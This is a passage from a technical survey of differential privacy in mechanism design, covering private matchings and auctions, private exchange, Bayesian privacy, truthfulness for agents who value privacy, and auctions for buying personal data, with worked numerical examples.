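*a* ≤ *e*^*ε*(1 − *b*) and *b* ≤ *e*^*ε*(1 − *a*).

Adding these and rearranging gives

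(*a* + *b*)/2 ≤ *e*^*ε*/(1 + *e*^*ε*).

The same holds for each person, whatever the others want. If all combinations of preferences are equally likely, on average at most a fraction *e*^*ε*/(1 + *e*^*ε*) of people get what they want. At *ε* = 0.1 this is 52.5%, compared with 50% for coin tosses. The designer can reach the limit by giving each person the medicine they asked for with that probability. Satisfying 95% of people would require an *ε* of nearly 3, and a change in one person's preference could then make an output 19 times as likely.

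Hsu, Huang and colleagues (2013), in *Private Matchings and Allocations*, prove a version of this bound that allows for *δ* and for a mechanism that sometimes fails. They then avoid it by changing who sees what. Under *joint differential privacy*, a definition due to Michael Kearns and co-authors, the bound applies only to what everyone except Ann receives:

Pr[*M*(*t*)₋ᵢ ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*t*′)₋ᵢ ∈ *S*],

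where *t* and *t*′ differ only in person *i*'s type, and *M*(*t*)₋ᵢ is the list of everyone's shares except *i*'s. This protects Ann even if all the others pool what they know, as long as none of them sees her share. The two medicines are then no problem. Everybody can have the one they want, because Ann's preference has no effect on what the others get.

### An auction that publishes only noisy counts

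When goods are scarce, Ann's preference affects the others, since a copy that goes to her cannot go to Ben. Hsu and colleagues consider *n* people who each want at most one good. There are *k* kinds of good with *s* copies of each, and all values lie between 0 and 1. The aim is to maximize the total value of the matching.

The starting point is a procedure that Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford published in 1982. Each kind of good has *s* copies and a price that starts at 0. People without a good take turns bidding on the kind whose value to them most exceeds its price. The last *s* people to bid on a kind hold its copies, so once all the copies are taken, each new bid displaces the earliest holder, who can bid again. The price rises by a small step after every *s* bids. When the bidding stops, everyone holds roughly their favourite good at the final prices, and the total value is close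 to its maximum. Nobody pays these prices, which are used only to coordinate the matching.

To make this private, the designer runs the auction internally and publishes a noisy count of the bids on each kind of good. Anyone can work out the prices from the counts. Ann can then use the price history and her own values to work out when she would have bid, whether others outbid her and what she receives. Hsu and colleagues call this the *billboard* model. If the billboard is differentially private, and each person's share depends only on the billboard and their own type, the whole matching is jointly differentially private. This is because Ann's type can affect the others' shares only through the billboard, which reveals little about her.

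Three adjustments keep the noise from ruining the result.

- The counter adds noise to the totals of blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps, and builds each running count from a few of these blocks. Over a million steps, no count combines more than about 20 noisy numbers.
- The designer holds back a few copies of each good, in case the noisy counts lead too many people to believe they have won.
- The auction stops once only a small fraction of people still want to bid. Each person therefore bids only a limited number of times, however many kinds of good there are, and the designer needs less noise to hide those bids.

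Each adjustment costs something, because the copies may go unsold, some people are still waiting when the auction stops, and the others hold only approximately their favourite good. Hsu and colleagues prove that the total value is nevertheless within *αn* of the maximum, with high probability, if the number of copies *s* is at least of order

1/(*α*³*ε*),

multiplied by powers of the logarithms of *n*, *k* and 1/*α*. So *α* is the average loss per person, and a larger market can make it as small as it likes without the required number of copies growing nearly as fast as the number of people.

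This result is about very large markets. For a million people, 100 kinds of good, *α* = *ε* = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula in the proof requires more than a trillion copies of each good, although a million copies of each would be enough to give everybody their favourite without an auction. The noise may do less damage in practice than the proof allows for, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

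Another weakness is that people could gain by lying. Nobody pays the prices, so Ann could win a scarce good by pretending to value it highly. Joint differential privacy doesn't prevent this because it doesn't limit how her report affects her own share.

Some loss is unavoidable when copies are few. With a single painting, Ben can tell that somebody else wanted it if he doesn't get it. To extend this to *s* copies, Hsu and colleagues imagine two goods and put *s* "spies" next to Ann, who all have the same weak preference for one of the goods. If Ann strongly prefers the other, an efficient matching gives every spy the good they want. If she prefers the same one, it has to turn one of them away. By comparing what they received, the spies can tell which good Ann wants. A jointly private mechanism must therefore often get such cases wrong, and for *ε* below 0.1 the average loss per person is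 at least about

1/(16*s*(*s* + 1)).

This is about 3% for one copy and 0.06% for ten. Equivalently, *s* must be at least of order 1/√*α*. For *α* = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 10 copies, while the auction's guarantee needs a million or more.

### Trading without money

Unlike the buyers in that market, everyone in an exchange brings a good. The most important example is kidney exchange, in which patients trade incompatible donors and the designer works from medical records. In *Private Pareto Optimal Exchange*, Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) require that the exchange always be individually rational. They call an exchange *α*-approximately Pareto optimal if no other exchange would help more than a fraction *α* of people without hurting anyone.

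Joint differential privacy makes these two aims incompatible. Suppose 100 people hold tea, 100 hold coffee, and everybody wants to swap, except perhaps Ann, who holds tea. Afterwards the other 199 people together count how many of them went from tea to coffee and how many from coffee to tea. If the second number is larger by one, Ann must have traded, and they can infer from individual rationality that she prefers coffee. Kannan and colleagues conclude that *α* must be at least 1 − *e*^*ε*/(1 + *e*^*ε*), which is 47.5% at *ε* = 0.1.

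The example supports the even stronger conclusion that almost no trade can occur in this market if the exchange is jointly private and never makes anyone worse off. If Ann prefers tea, she trades with probability 0. Since *e*^*ε* times 0 is still 0, she cannot trade when she prefers coffee either, and the same goes for everyone else. Under the looser definition, each person who wants to swap can do so with probability at most *δ*.

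Kannan and colleagues respond with a weaker definition, *marginal differential privacy*, which limits what any single participant learns from their own share.

| Version | Who might try to learn Ann's type | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anyone | Everybody's share, including Ann's |
| Joint | All the other participants together | Everybody's share except Ann's |
| Marginal | Any one other participant | That participant's own share |

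Under the marginal version, Ben and the others can no longer count the swaps. Kannan and colleagues adapt the top trading cycles procedure to take advantage of this. They draw a point for each kind of good, and an arrow from one kind to another for the people who hold the first and most want the second. The designer counts the people on each arrow, adds noise, and subtracts a safety margin so that the noisy count is almost certainly below the true one. Whenever the arrows form a loop, the designer picks the same number of people at random from each arrow in it, and they trade. When no loop is left, the designer removes a kind of good that few people still hold. Those holders keep what they have, and anyone who wanted that good points to their next choice.

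Suppose 100 people, including Ann and Ben, hold tea and want coffee, and the designer randomly picks 90 of them to trade. Ben's chance of trading is 90%. If Ann had wanted something else, his chance would have been 90 in 99, or about 91%, so he learns almost nothing about her from whether he trades.

The resulting exchange is always individually rational. With *n* people and *k* kinds of good, *α* is of order *k*^(9/2)/(*εn*), ignoring logarithms. It therefore shrinks to zero as the market grows, provided that *k* grows more slowly than *n*^(2/9). For a million people, *n*^(2/9) is about 22. That is restrictive for a general barter site, but Kannan and colleagues expect the number of kinds to stay constant in applications such as kidney exchange. Their guarantee also requires a small positive *δ*, because the argument about zero probabilities would otherwise rule out trade here too.

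Long cycles explain why many kinds of good are a problem. Suppose person 1 holds good 1 and wants good 2, person 2 holds good 2 and wants good 3, and so on up to person *k* − 1, who wants good *k*. Ann holds good *k* and wants either good 1 or to keep what she has. Everyone else holds good *k* and is happy with it. If Ann wants good 1, all *k* people in the circle can trade and get their favourites. If she doesn't, nobody can trade at all. Any one of them therefore learns Ann's preference with certainty from their own share, without talking to anybody. To protect her, the designer must often refuse the trade and leave *k* people worse off than they could have been. Kannan and colleagues show that *α* must consequently be at least

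(*k*/*n*)(1 − *e*^*ε*/(1 + *e*^*ε*)),

which is 0.475*k*/*n* at *ε* = 0.1. In the noisy auction, by contrast, the number of copies needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of kinds.

A stock of goods that belong to nobody makes joint differential privacy possible again. In kidney exchange, these could come from deceased donors or living donors who want nothing in return. The others can no longer deduce from the balance of swaps whether Ann traded. According to Kannan and colleagues, a stock of order *k*√*n*/*ε* is enough, again ignoring logarithmic factors. They leave open whether a private exchange can also give people a reason to report their preferences truthfully.

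### Letting other people's types supply the noise

A deliberately random choice would be hard to defend in some decisions, such as presidential elections and kidney allocation, which Leung and Lui mention. They keep the efficient rule, add no noise and use no payments. They assume that each person's type is drawn independently from some distribution, so that an observer's uncertainty about everyone else protects privacy in the way that added noise would.

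Suppose 1,001 people vote for one of two candidates, and each of the 1,000 voters other than Ann is equally likely to choose either. The published count is 521 to 480. By the binomial formula, this count is 521/480, or 1.085, times as likely if Ann voted for the leading candidate as if she voted for the other. That is within the limit for *ε* = 0.1, even though the count is exact. Very lopsided counts would reveal more, but they are rare, and *δ* allows for their small probability. Publishing only the winner's name would reveal even less.

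Leung and Lui call the condition *Bayesian differential privacy*. It requires the outcome to be nearly independent of any one report, given the randomness of the rest, even if some fixed number of people report whatever they like. For an election with any number of candidates, each of whom expects at least a fixed share of the votes, they prove that *ε* can be *n*^(−2/5), with a *δ* that shrinks faster than any power of *n*. The most anyone can gain by lying is of order *n*^(−1/5), even for groups of up to about *n*^(1/5) voters and if a constant fraction of the others vote arbitrarily. For a decision on whether to build a bridge, based on the sum of everyone's reported benefits, *ε* and *δ* are of order *n*^(−1/4), and the gain from lying is of order *n*^(−1/8).

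This privacy depends on observers being uncertain about how other people voted, which the designer cannot enforce. An observer who already knows nearly everybody's vote can subtract those votes from the count and learn Ann's. Correlated types cause a similar problem. If Ann's whole family always votes the same way, the count contains several copies of her preference. Differential privacy in its usual form avoids the first problem, because the designer supplies the noise and nobody else knows it.

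### Learning a price from past trades

An outcome may also compromise the privacy of people who have already left the market. Suppose a broker posts one price to a seller and a buyer, who trade if the seller's value is no higher than the price and the buyer's is no lower. The broker chooses the price from a record of how much *N* earlier pairs valued their goods. A fixed price is strategy-proof and individually rational for the new pair, but it may reveal something about the earlier pairs. If two prices would have done equally well in the past, changing one entry in the record can change which of them the broker posts.

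Di Gregorio, Fusco and colleagues (2026) ask in *Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* how large the record must be for the broker to choose well while protecting each pair in it. They measure success by either the broker's profit or the *gain from trade*, which is the buyer's value minus the seller's when the two trade. Values lie between 0 and 1, and the average profit or gain should be within *α* of the best possible.

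Without further assumptions, for any number *N* of recorded pairs, any *ε* and any *α* below 1/80, there is a distribution of values for which an *ε*-differentially private broker fails to come within *α* of the best gain from trade. The proof uses a long list of target prices, each paired with a distribution for which only prices very near the target do well. With data from that distribution, a successful broker must post such a price at least, say, a third of the time. But any two records of *N* pairs differ in at most *N* entries, so replacing one with the other changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most *e*^(*Nε*). Whatever the record, the broker must therefore post a price near each target with probability at least *e*^(−*Nε*)/3. If there are enough targets, these probabilities add up to more than 1, which is impossible. A similar argument covers profit for *α* below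 1/64.

For a record of 1,000 pairs and *ε* = 0.1, the argument requires more than *e*^100 targets, so they have to be extremely close together. If all values are in whole cents, the broker can use the exponential mechanism to choose from a finite list of prices that always includes the best one.

Di Gregorio and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the distribution is *σ-smooth*, which means that its density never exceeds 1/*σ*. A small change in the price then has only a small effect, so the broker can choose from a fixed grid of prices, with their average gain in the record as the score. Ignoring logarithms, this takes about

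1/*α*² + 1/(*εα*)

past pairs. Even a broker who ignored privacy would need about 1/*α*², so privacy adds little unless *ε* is smaller than *α*. For *α* = 0.05, *ε* = 0.1, *σ* = 0.5 and a 5% chance of failure, the full formula gives about 97,000 pairs, and a third of that comes from the privacy term.

Profit is harder to maximize, because the best mechanism may charge the buyer more than it pays the seller and may base each side's price on the other's report. The number of pairs needed is about 1/(*σεα*²), with much larger constants. The number of candidate mechanisms grows exponentially in 1/*α*, so the broker cannot score them one by one. Di Gregorio and colleagues represent each candidate as a path across a grid, from one corner to the opposite one, and choose a path step by step with probabilities that reproduce the exponential mechanism exactly. This takes polynomial time.

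## Do people still tell the truth when they mind being known?

Differential privacy limits what an outcome reveals about Ann, but most proofs that she will report honestly still assume that she cares only about the outcome. If she also minds what others learn, her utility is

value of the outcome − privacy cost,

where the *privacy cost* is what she loses because others know more about her. Even a tiny cost can make her lie if her report rarely matters.

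Suppose Ann and 1,000 other people vote by show of hands on whether to build a library in the north or the south of town. A northern library is worth $1,000 more to Ann than a southern one, but her friends all live in the south, and she would pay a cent to keep them from seeing her vote north. Her vote decides the result only if the other 1,000 votes split evenly. If each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, this happens about 2.5% of the time, so an honest vote is worth about $25 to her. If each votes north with probability 60%, the chance is about 1 in 29 billion, and an honest vote is worth less than a ten-millionth of a dollar. That is less than the cent she would pay for privacy, so she votes south. Majority voting is therefore strategy-proof only when voters don't mind others learning their preferences.

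### Noise as imaginary participants

Noise can hide a person's report, but it can also give them a new reason to lie. Xiao (2012), in *Is Privacy Compatible with Truthfulness?*, shows this with the placement of a facility, such as a bus stop, on a straight road. Ben lives at one end, Ann lives two-thirds of the way along, and each wants the stop close to home. The exponential mechanism picks a point at random, favouring points with a low total distance to the two homes. If Ann is honest, all points between the homes are equally likely, and points beyond hers are less likely. If she claims to live at the far end, every point on the road becomes equally likely, including those beyond her home. When the probability of each point is proportional to *e*^(−total distance), the lie reduces her average distance from the stop from 0.284 to 0.278 of the road's length. The gain is small, but she would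 gain nothing by lying under a simple strategy-proof rule that puts the stop at the median home.

Xiao also found a way to make such rules private while keeping them strategy-proof. It works when there are only a few possible types, say *q*, and the designer's aim depends only on how many people have each type. The designer counts the people of each type, adds *τ* imaginary people to each count, then adds or subtracts a random number no larger than *τ*, and runs the original mechanism on the resulting counts. Whatever the random numbers are, Ann takes part in the original mechanism alongside some imaginary people, and lying gains her nothing there. Without the extra *τ*, some counts could fall below zero, and this argument might fail if they were rounded up to zero.

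The resulting mechanism is differentially private in the looser sense that allows a small *δ*. If each person's utility lies between −1 and 1, total utility is at most about 4*qτ* below the original mechanism's, where *τ* is of order log(*q*/*δ*)/*ε*. With 11 possible bus stops (*q* = 11), *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* of one in a million, *τ* is 325, so the total distance may exceed the minimum by up to 14,300 road lengths. In a city of a million, that is at most 1.4% of the road per person. In a town of 1,000, the bound is more than one road length per person, so it guarantees nothing.

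The method also works with payments. Xiao applies it to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each person for the loss they cause everyone else. The result covers any problem where there are few types and the goal is to maximize total value, as long as nobody sees what anyone else pays.

### When the city publishes its table

Up to this point Ann's utility still contains no privacy cost. In the first version of the paper, from 2011, Xiao made the cost proportional to the *mutual information* between a person's type *X* and the published output *Y*:

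*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*X*, *Y*),

where *H* is entropy, measured here in bits. This is the average amount by which seeing *Y* reduces an observer's uncertainty about *X*. If Ann is equally likely to want the north or the south, publishing her true preference reveals 1 bit. Publishing an answer that matches her preference 52.5% of the time, the most that *ε* = 0.1 allows, reveals about 0.0018 bits. An answer that has nothing to do with her preference reveals none, so Ann can always avoid the cost by giving the same report whatever her type.

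Suppose a city chooses a hospital site by taking the median of noisy counts, as in the bus stop example, and then publishes the counts because other agencies might find them useful. Xiao thought agencies might plausibly do this. Publishing them doesn't affect the choice of site, and the noise already made the counts differentially private, so the mechanism is still strategy-proof and private by the usual definitions.

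But suppose that everyone except Ann lives at the western end of the road. The hospital will almost certainly go there whatever she reports. If the mechanism is 2*ε*-differentially private and there are *n* people, honesty can improve her expected result by at most

*e*^(−(1 − *e*^(−*ε*))²*n*)

when *n* is large. For *ε* = 0.1 and a million people, this is less than *e*^(−9,000). Her privacy cost doesn't shrink in the same way, because an honest report always raises the count for her own location by one. Under the assumptions in Xiao's later version, which replaces mutual information with a more general cost, honesty costs her at least an amount proportional to *ε*, however many others take part. Unless she values her privacy at practically nothing, she does better to claim that she lives at the western end, wherever she really lives. Xiao notes that the result also holds for mutual information,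 with a longer proof.

A more general theorem covers any publication that can be used to answer a rich enough set of counting questions accurately, such as how many households have two children. Every possible database can be changed in a small fraction of its entries so that somebody loses at least a fixed amount of privacy by being honest. The theorem concerns the worst case, and Xiao knows of no version for mutual information, which is an average.

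### Charging for each outcome

Chen, Chong and colleagues (2012), in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy*, look at the particular outcome that occurs. Let *r* be the others' reports and *M* the mechanism. They assume that the privacy cost of outcome *o* to Ann is at most

*F*(max Pr[*M*(*t*′, *r*) = *o*] / Pr[*M*(*t*″, *r*) = *o*]),

where the maximum is over all pairs of reports *t*′ and *t*″ that Ann could make, and *F*(*x*) approaches 0 as *x* approaches 1. If *o* was about equally likely whatever she reported, it costs her little. The cost can also be negative, down to the same limit, since some disclosures are flattering. It may depend on the mechanism and on what others report, but not on Ann's own report. An observer who expects honest votes draws the same conclusion from a given outcome whether or not she was honest.

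Their version of the library vote adds noise to the result. The designer draws a whole number *z* with probability proportional to *e*^(−*ε*|*z*|/2), builds in the north if its lead is at least *z*, and announces only the site. (The paper has *e*^(−*ε*|*z*|), but one changed vote moves the lead by two, so *ε*-differential privacy requires the smaller exponent.)

To see whether Ann votes honestly, fix the others' votes and *z*. If her vote doesn't change the site, lying changes neither the value she receives nor her privacy cost. If it does change the site, honesty gives her the north and lying gives her the south. Honesty then gains her $1,000 in value, and it raises her privacy cost by at most 2*F*(*e*^*ε*), because neither outcome can cost or benefit her by more than *F*(*e*^*ε*). She therefore votes honestly if

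1,000 ≥ 2*F*(*e*^*ε*).

For example, if *F*(*x*) is $2,000 times ln *x*, then *F*(*e*^*ε*) is $200 at *ε* = 0.1, and the condition holds easily. By the same argument, she prefers voting to staying at home.

The condition doesn't depend on the number of voters or the closeness of the race. Suppose 600 of the others vote north and 400 vote south. At *ε* = 0.1, Ann's vote changes the site about once in 450,000 times, so voting honestly gains her 0.22 cents on average. But her privacy cost also changes only when the site does, so voting honestly raises it by at most 0.09 cents on average. In the show of hands, she bore the one-cent privacy cost every time.

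At *ε* = 0.1, the number of townspeople who get the site they want is on average less than four below the maximum, whether a thousand people vote or a million.

The argument works only if the city announces nothing but the hospital's site. If the city publishes its table, any change in Ann's report changes the published counts, even when the hospital stays where it is.

Payments create a similar difficulty, because Ann can learn something about the others from her own bill. When people can value the options differently, Chen and colleagues base payments on noisy totals. They publish how far each losing option fell behind, but only for options close enough to the winner that one person's report could have mattered. Honesty is then best only on average over the noise, and the proof holds only for much lower privacy costs. With two options, values from $0 to $1,000 in steps of $100, and *ε*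 = 0.1, *F*(*e*^*ε*) must be at most about $1.14, compared with $500 in the simple vote.

### A worst-case bound and a large crowd

Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky (2011), in *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design*, object to using mutual information to measure privacy loss. In their example, Ann asks Ben whether he wants rye or wholewheat bread, and she thinks the two equally likely. If he answers honestly, the mutual information between his taste and his answer is 1 bit. If he tosses a coin, it is 0, so by this measure the coin protects him completely. But Ann hears "rye" half the time in both cases, and unless she knows how he chose his answer, she will believe the same thing about him.

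Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky assume only an upper bound on a person's privacy cost, rather than proposing a better measure. The bound is *v* times *ε*, where *v* differs from person to person. They also treat *v* as sensitive, because people with something to hide may value privacy more.

The simplest application is a poll. A publisher wants to know which of its magazines is most popular, and sends each respondent a copy of the one they name without seeing who receives which. It uses the exponential mechanism to choose the winner it announces. If Ann's favourite is worth $2 more to her than any other and her *v* is $10, lying costs her at least $2 and saves her at most $10 times *ε*, so she is honest whenever *ε* is below 0.2. The publisher also asks for *v* and ignores anyone who reports a value above a threshold.

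Most mechanisms don't reward each person separately for answering honestly. The general construction adds such a reward by extending the punishing mechanism of Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz. Suppose a seller must price a program at $5 or $10, and each of a million buyers values it at $0, $5 or $10. With probability *λ*, the seller picks between the two prices at random instead of using the exponential mechanism. Reports are binding either way, and nobody who reports a value below the price can buy.

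Measure utility in units of $10, so that it lies between −1 and 1. Under the exponential mechanism, a lie improves a buyer's expected result by at most 4*ε* and saves at most *vε* in privacy cost. Under the random price, it has at least a 1/|*S*| chance of leading to the wrong purchase decision, where |*S*| is the number of possible prices. If the wrong decision costs at least *g*, honesty is best for everyone with

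(*v* + 4)*ε* ≤ *λg*/|*S*|.

No choice of *λ* and *ε* satisfies this for arbitrarily large *v*, so the construction also requires that, for some *α* below 1, at most *n*^*α* of the *n* people have a *v* above *n*^*α*. If *v* comes from a distribution with a finite mean, *α* = 1/2 is enough, and distributions with fewer extreme values allow a smaller *α*. People above the threshold may lie, but they still get *ε*-differential privacy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the result falls short of the best possible by order *n*^((1+*α*)/2), which becomes negligible relative to *n* as the population grows.

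A million people is not very large by this standard. For the program, let *α* be 1/4 and *g* be $2.50. The best choice of *λ* is then about 9%, and *ε* has to be about 0.0003. Revenue could be as high as $10 million, and the guarantee allows a shortfall of $1.8 million.

The worst-case bound requires a weaker assumption about people, but it cannot by itself guarantee honesty in the lopsided library vote. If Ann's *v* is $2,000, the bound allows her privacy cost to be as high as $200, while her honest vote gains her only 0.22 cents. Nissim and colleagues therefore need a direct reward for honesty or control over what people do afterwards. Chen and colleagues need neither, but they must assume that Ann's cost follows the probabilities of each separate outcome.

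### When every equilibrium has to work

Even if honesty is an equilibrium, a mechanism may have other equilibria that lead to the wrong outcome. *Full implementation* requires every equilibrium to give the outcome that the choice rule prescribes. In *Privacy in Implementation*, Gradwohl (2013) asks when this is possible for people who care what they reveal. The participants already know each other's types, so they are hiding them only from the designer and outsiders. Cabinet ministers who know their colleagues' views but worry about what their constituents will learn are in roughly this position.

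Suppose three ministers vote yes or no, the majority wins, and each prefers that the designer not know their true opinion. If all three want "no", any one of them can mislead the designer by voting "yes" without changing the result, so honest voting is not an equilibrium. If the ministers cared only about the result, honest voting would be an equilibrium, but so would everyone voting "no" regardless of what they want.

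Economists already had mechanisms that remove such bad equilibria. In one by Eric Maskin, each participant reports the preferences of the whole group, and anyone who disagrees with the rest can trigger a different procedure. But this mechanism and most others of its kind reveal everybody's preferences to the designer. Whether they still work depends on how people rank privacy against results:

- If everyone prefers any outcome that reveals nothing to any outcome that reveals something, no mechanism can fully implement a rule unless the rule always picks the same outcome.
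- If everyone puts the outcome first and considers privacy only to break ties, a broad class of rules remains implementable. With at least three participants, the class includes every rule that a mechanism with several stages could implement before, provided the rule always accepts an outcome that all but one of them like best.

The second result allows the mechanism to reveal everything. Gradwohl then asks for mechanisms with an equilibrium that reveals only the outcome. If there are two possible outcomes and everyone sends a single message at the same time, only constant rules and dictatorships can be implemented this way, as long as any two participants may disagree. This is true even if nobody cares about privacy.

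The example of the three ministers shows why. To reveal only the result, they must send the same messages whenever "no" should win. Now suppose a majority wants "yes", but all three send the messages meant for "no". This must not be an equilibrium, so somebody who wants "yes", say Ann, must be able to change the result to "yes" by sending a different message. But then she can do the same when she alone wants "yes", because the other two send the same messages in both cases. Only a rule that always gives Ann what she wants avoids this problem.

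Adding a second stage solves the problem. In the first stage, everyone names an outcome. If they all agree, the designer carries it out and learns nothing else. If they don't, they move on to a mechanism that reveals everything. If the others agree on the wrong outcome, someone will have reason to object despite the exposure. In equilibrium nobody needs to object, so the second stage never takes place. Gradwohl proves that this works for the same broad class of rules, if people put the outcome ahead of privacy and weakly prefer revealing only the outcome to revealing everything.

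The second stage relies on a rather artificial device, in which some disputes go to whoever names the highest number. Gradwohl concedes that this is unrealistic, although the same device appears in the standard theory. But the method is exact and works for as few as three people. The noisy mechanisms need large groups and sometimes choose the wrong outcome. They also need cryptography or a trusted party to hide the messages, so they can't be used for recorded votes in a legislature.

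### Are the cost functions too convenient?

None of these models derives Ann's preference for privacy from what happens to her when others know something about her. Pai and Roth describe the literature that does this as limited. It is therefore fair to suspect that researchers chose the cost functions because they make the proofs work. Mutual information, for example, treats every bit alike, but people probably care more about the first digit of their salary than the last. *Privacy Preserving Auctions*, by Eilat, Eliaz and Mu, nevertheless uses it to measure what an outsider learns about the winner from the price. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they subtract privacy losses from other utility, dollar for dollar, for simplicity.

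The best reply is that a proof of honesty needs only an upper limit on the privacy cost, and there are reasons to think one exists. Nissim and colleagues suppose that Ann's privacy cost comes from being treated worse later by people who have seen the outcome. Differential privacy limits this harm in the same way it limits the gain from lying. If $2,000 is at stake in her later dealings, her report can cost her at most about $210 at *ε* = 0.1. Chen and colleagues argue similarly that if no report from Ann could have changed the probability of an outcome by more than a factor of *x*, seeing that outcome cannot change the probability an observer assigns to any of her possible types by more than that factor.

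Chen and colleagues also discuss cases that fit their model badly:

- A slight change in beliefs about a job candidate may move her down one place in a ranking and cost her the job. They answer that she doesn't usually know where the cut-off is, so from her point of view only the probability of rejection changes slightly. That is less reassuring for someone who knows she is a borderline case.
- If everyone in a precinct supports the same candidate, the result reveals Ann's preference however she votes. The model doesn't count this as a cost, because it takes the other votes as given.
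- Some people may dislike giving a certain answer because of how it makes them see themselves, even if nobody else ever finds out.

The impossibility results need the opposite assumption, that the loss of privacy from being honest bothers people by at least a certain amount. Xiao assumes this directly, so the result about published tables does not apply to someone who isn't bothered by a change of one in a noisy count. Some other negative results do not depend on one convenient formula for privacy costs. *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals*, by Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao, extends an earlier impossibility theorem about buying personal data to a much wider class of these costs.

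Xiao replies to the sandwich example that the right measure depends on the observer. An observer who expects Ben to act strategically will learn little from his answer, while one who expects honesty will believe it. This disagreement doesn't affect the noisy library vote, because Chen and colleagues prove that any mechanism that is truthful under their assumption is also truthful when the cost is mutual information.

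Even if the upper limits are right, the designer can't choose *ε* without knowing roughly how large *F* or *v* is for the participants. These papers assume such numbers without measuring them.

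## Can people be paid for the privacy they give up?

A designer who doesn't know how much people mind a loss of privacy could ask each person to name a price. Ghosh and Roth (2011), in *Selling Privacy at Auction*, consider an analyst who wants to know how many of *n* people have some trait, such as an embarrassing illness. A hospital already holds the records, so nobody can lie about being ill, but the analyst must pay people for the use of their data. Person *i* loses *v*ᵢ*ε* when an *ε*-differentially private calculation uses their record, where *v*ᵢ is their *privacy value*, known only to them.

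Offering everyone the same small fee would be simpler, but only the people who mind losing privacy least would accept it. If ill people mind more than healthy people, the analyst would count too few ill people.

### Buying from nearly everyone

Ghosh and Roth call an estimate *k-accurate* if its error is less than *k* at least two-thirds of the time. They first show how much privacy people must give up for an estimate to be *αn*/4-accurate: at least (1 − *α*)*n* of them must each have an *ε* of at least 1/(*αn*).

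To see why, suppose more than *αn* people had a smaller *ε*. At least *αn*/2 of them have the same record, say "healthy". If *αn*/2 of these people were ill instead, the true count would rise by *αn*/2, but the probability of any set of estimates would fall by a factor of at most *e*^(1/2). The estimate would still be close to the old count at least 40% of the time, and so too far from the new one. Random sampling doesn't avoid this, because everyone who might be in the sample loses some privacy.

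So the analyst has to buy a little privacy from almost everybody. With a budget *B*, the analyst sorts people by the values they name, lowest first, and buys from the first *k*, where *k* is the largest number for which

*v*ₖ/(*n* − *k*) ≤ *B*/*k*.

Each seller receives the smaller of *B*/*k* and *v*ₖ₊₁/(*n* − *k*). The analyst publishes the number of sellers who are ill, plus (*n* − *k*)/2 for the people left out, plus random noise with an average size of *n* − *k*. This gives each seller an *ε* of 1/(*n* − *k*).

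Suppose 1,000 people have privacy values of $1, $2 and so on up to $1,000, and the budget is $8,100. Then *k* is 900, and each seller gets $9 for an *ε* of 0.01. Ann, whose value is $500, loses $5 worth of privacy, so she comes out $4 ahead. She would get the same $9 if she reported a value of $850, and nothing if she reported $950, so she has no reason to lie. The estimate is within 160 of the truth with probability at least 2/3. Halving that error would mean paying 950 people $19 each, or $18,050 in total.

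The method suits large populations better. For 100,000 people with the same spread of values, $8,100 buys the same percentage accuracy, at nine cents per person paid.

The estimate remains usable even if illness affects people's prices, because the correction for the 100 people left out would be only 50 too low if all of them were ill. Ghosh and Roth prove that, for the same budget, no comparable auction that pays all its sellers the same price is more accurate. An analyst with a fixed accuracy target can instead pay every seller what the next person in line would have lost, here $9.01.

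### When the price gives the seller away

This auction protects people's records but not the prices they name. If Ann visits a cancer specialist and then doubles her price, anyone who notices can guess why. Pai and Roth imagine an AIDS survey in which the prices fall into a low group and a high group. The surveyor would learn something about how common AIDS is before buying any data, and people who foresee this may name a false price.

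Ghosh and Roth therefore also consider a stricter model, in which *ε* covers the price as well as the record. Its assumptions are:

- Privacy values can be arbitrarily large.
- Person *i* loses exactly *v*ᵢ*ε*ᵢ, where *ε*ᵢ limits the effect of changing both their value and their record. There is no allowance *δ* for rare exceptions.
- Observers see the estimate and the total the analyst pays, but not the individual payments.
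- The mechanism asks people for their values and always pays them at least what they lose.

Under these assumptions, no mechanism with finite payments is *k*-accurate for any *k* below *n*/2. An analyst with no data can guess *n*/2 and be off by at most *n*/2. The proof has three steps.

1. Whatever the records are, the estimate falls on one side of *n*/2 at least half the time, say the lower side. If everyone were ill, it would have to be above *n*/2 at least two-thirds of the time. Changing everyone's record can raise the probability of a high estimate by a factor of at most *e*^(Σ*ε*ᵢ). So 2/3 ≤ *e*^(Σ*ε*ᵢ)/2, and the *ε*ᵢ must add up to at least ln(4/3), or about 0.288, whatever the privacy values are.
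2. If everyone's privacy value is at least $1 million, the analyst must therefore always pay at least $288,000.
3. The total payment is part of what observers see, so it must be differentially private too. As in the exchange of tea for coffee, whatever is impossible under one list of types must then be impossible under every list. The analyst must therefore pay at least $288,000 even when everyone's privacy value is $1. The same argument works with $1 billion or any larger value, so no finite total is enough.

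Capping privacy values would block the second step. But people whose values exceed the cap would not take part, and the analyst would again have a biased sample of unknown size.

### A stronger impossibility

In *Redrawing the Boundaries*, Nissim and colleagues find two loopholes in this proof. The third step fails if the definition of privacy allows even a tiny *δ*, or if observers can't see the payments. With hidden payments, the analyst could pay each person *v*ᵢ*ε* and publish a noisy count. This would be accurate and leave nobody worse off, but everyone would have a reason to exaggerate their *v*ᵢ.

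Their own theorem closes both loopholes by requiring some truthfulness. Observers see only the estimate. The theorem makes three assumptions about privacy losses:

- They are never negative.
- If changing a person's type would change the probability of some set of estimates by at least 1/(6*n*), that person's loss exceeds any given sum once their privacy value is high enough.
- People with a privacy value of 0 have the same loss whatever value they report.

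Nissim and colleagues consider mechanisms that leave nobody worse off, make finite payments when everyone's privacy value is 0, and give people with a value of 0 no reason to lie. They prove that no such mechanism can reliably distinguish a population where everyone is healthy from one where everyone is ill, even if nobody in either population minds losing privacy.

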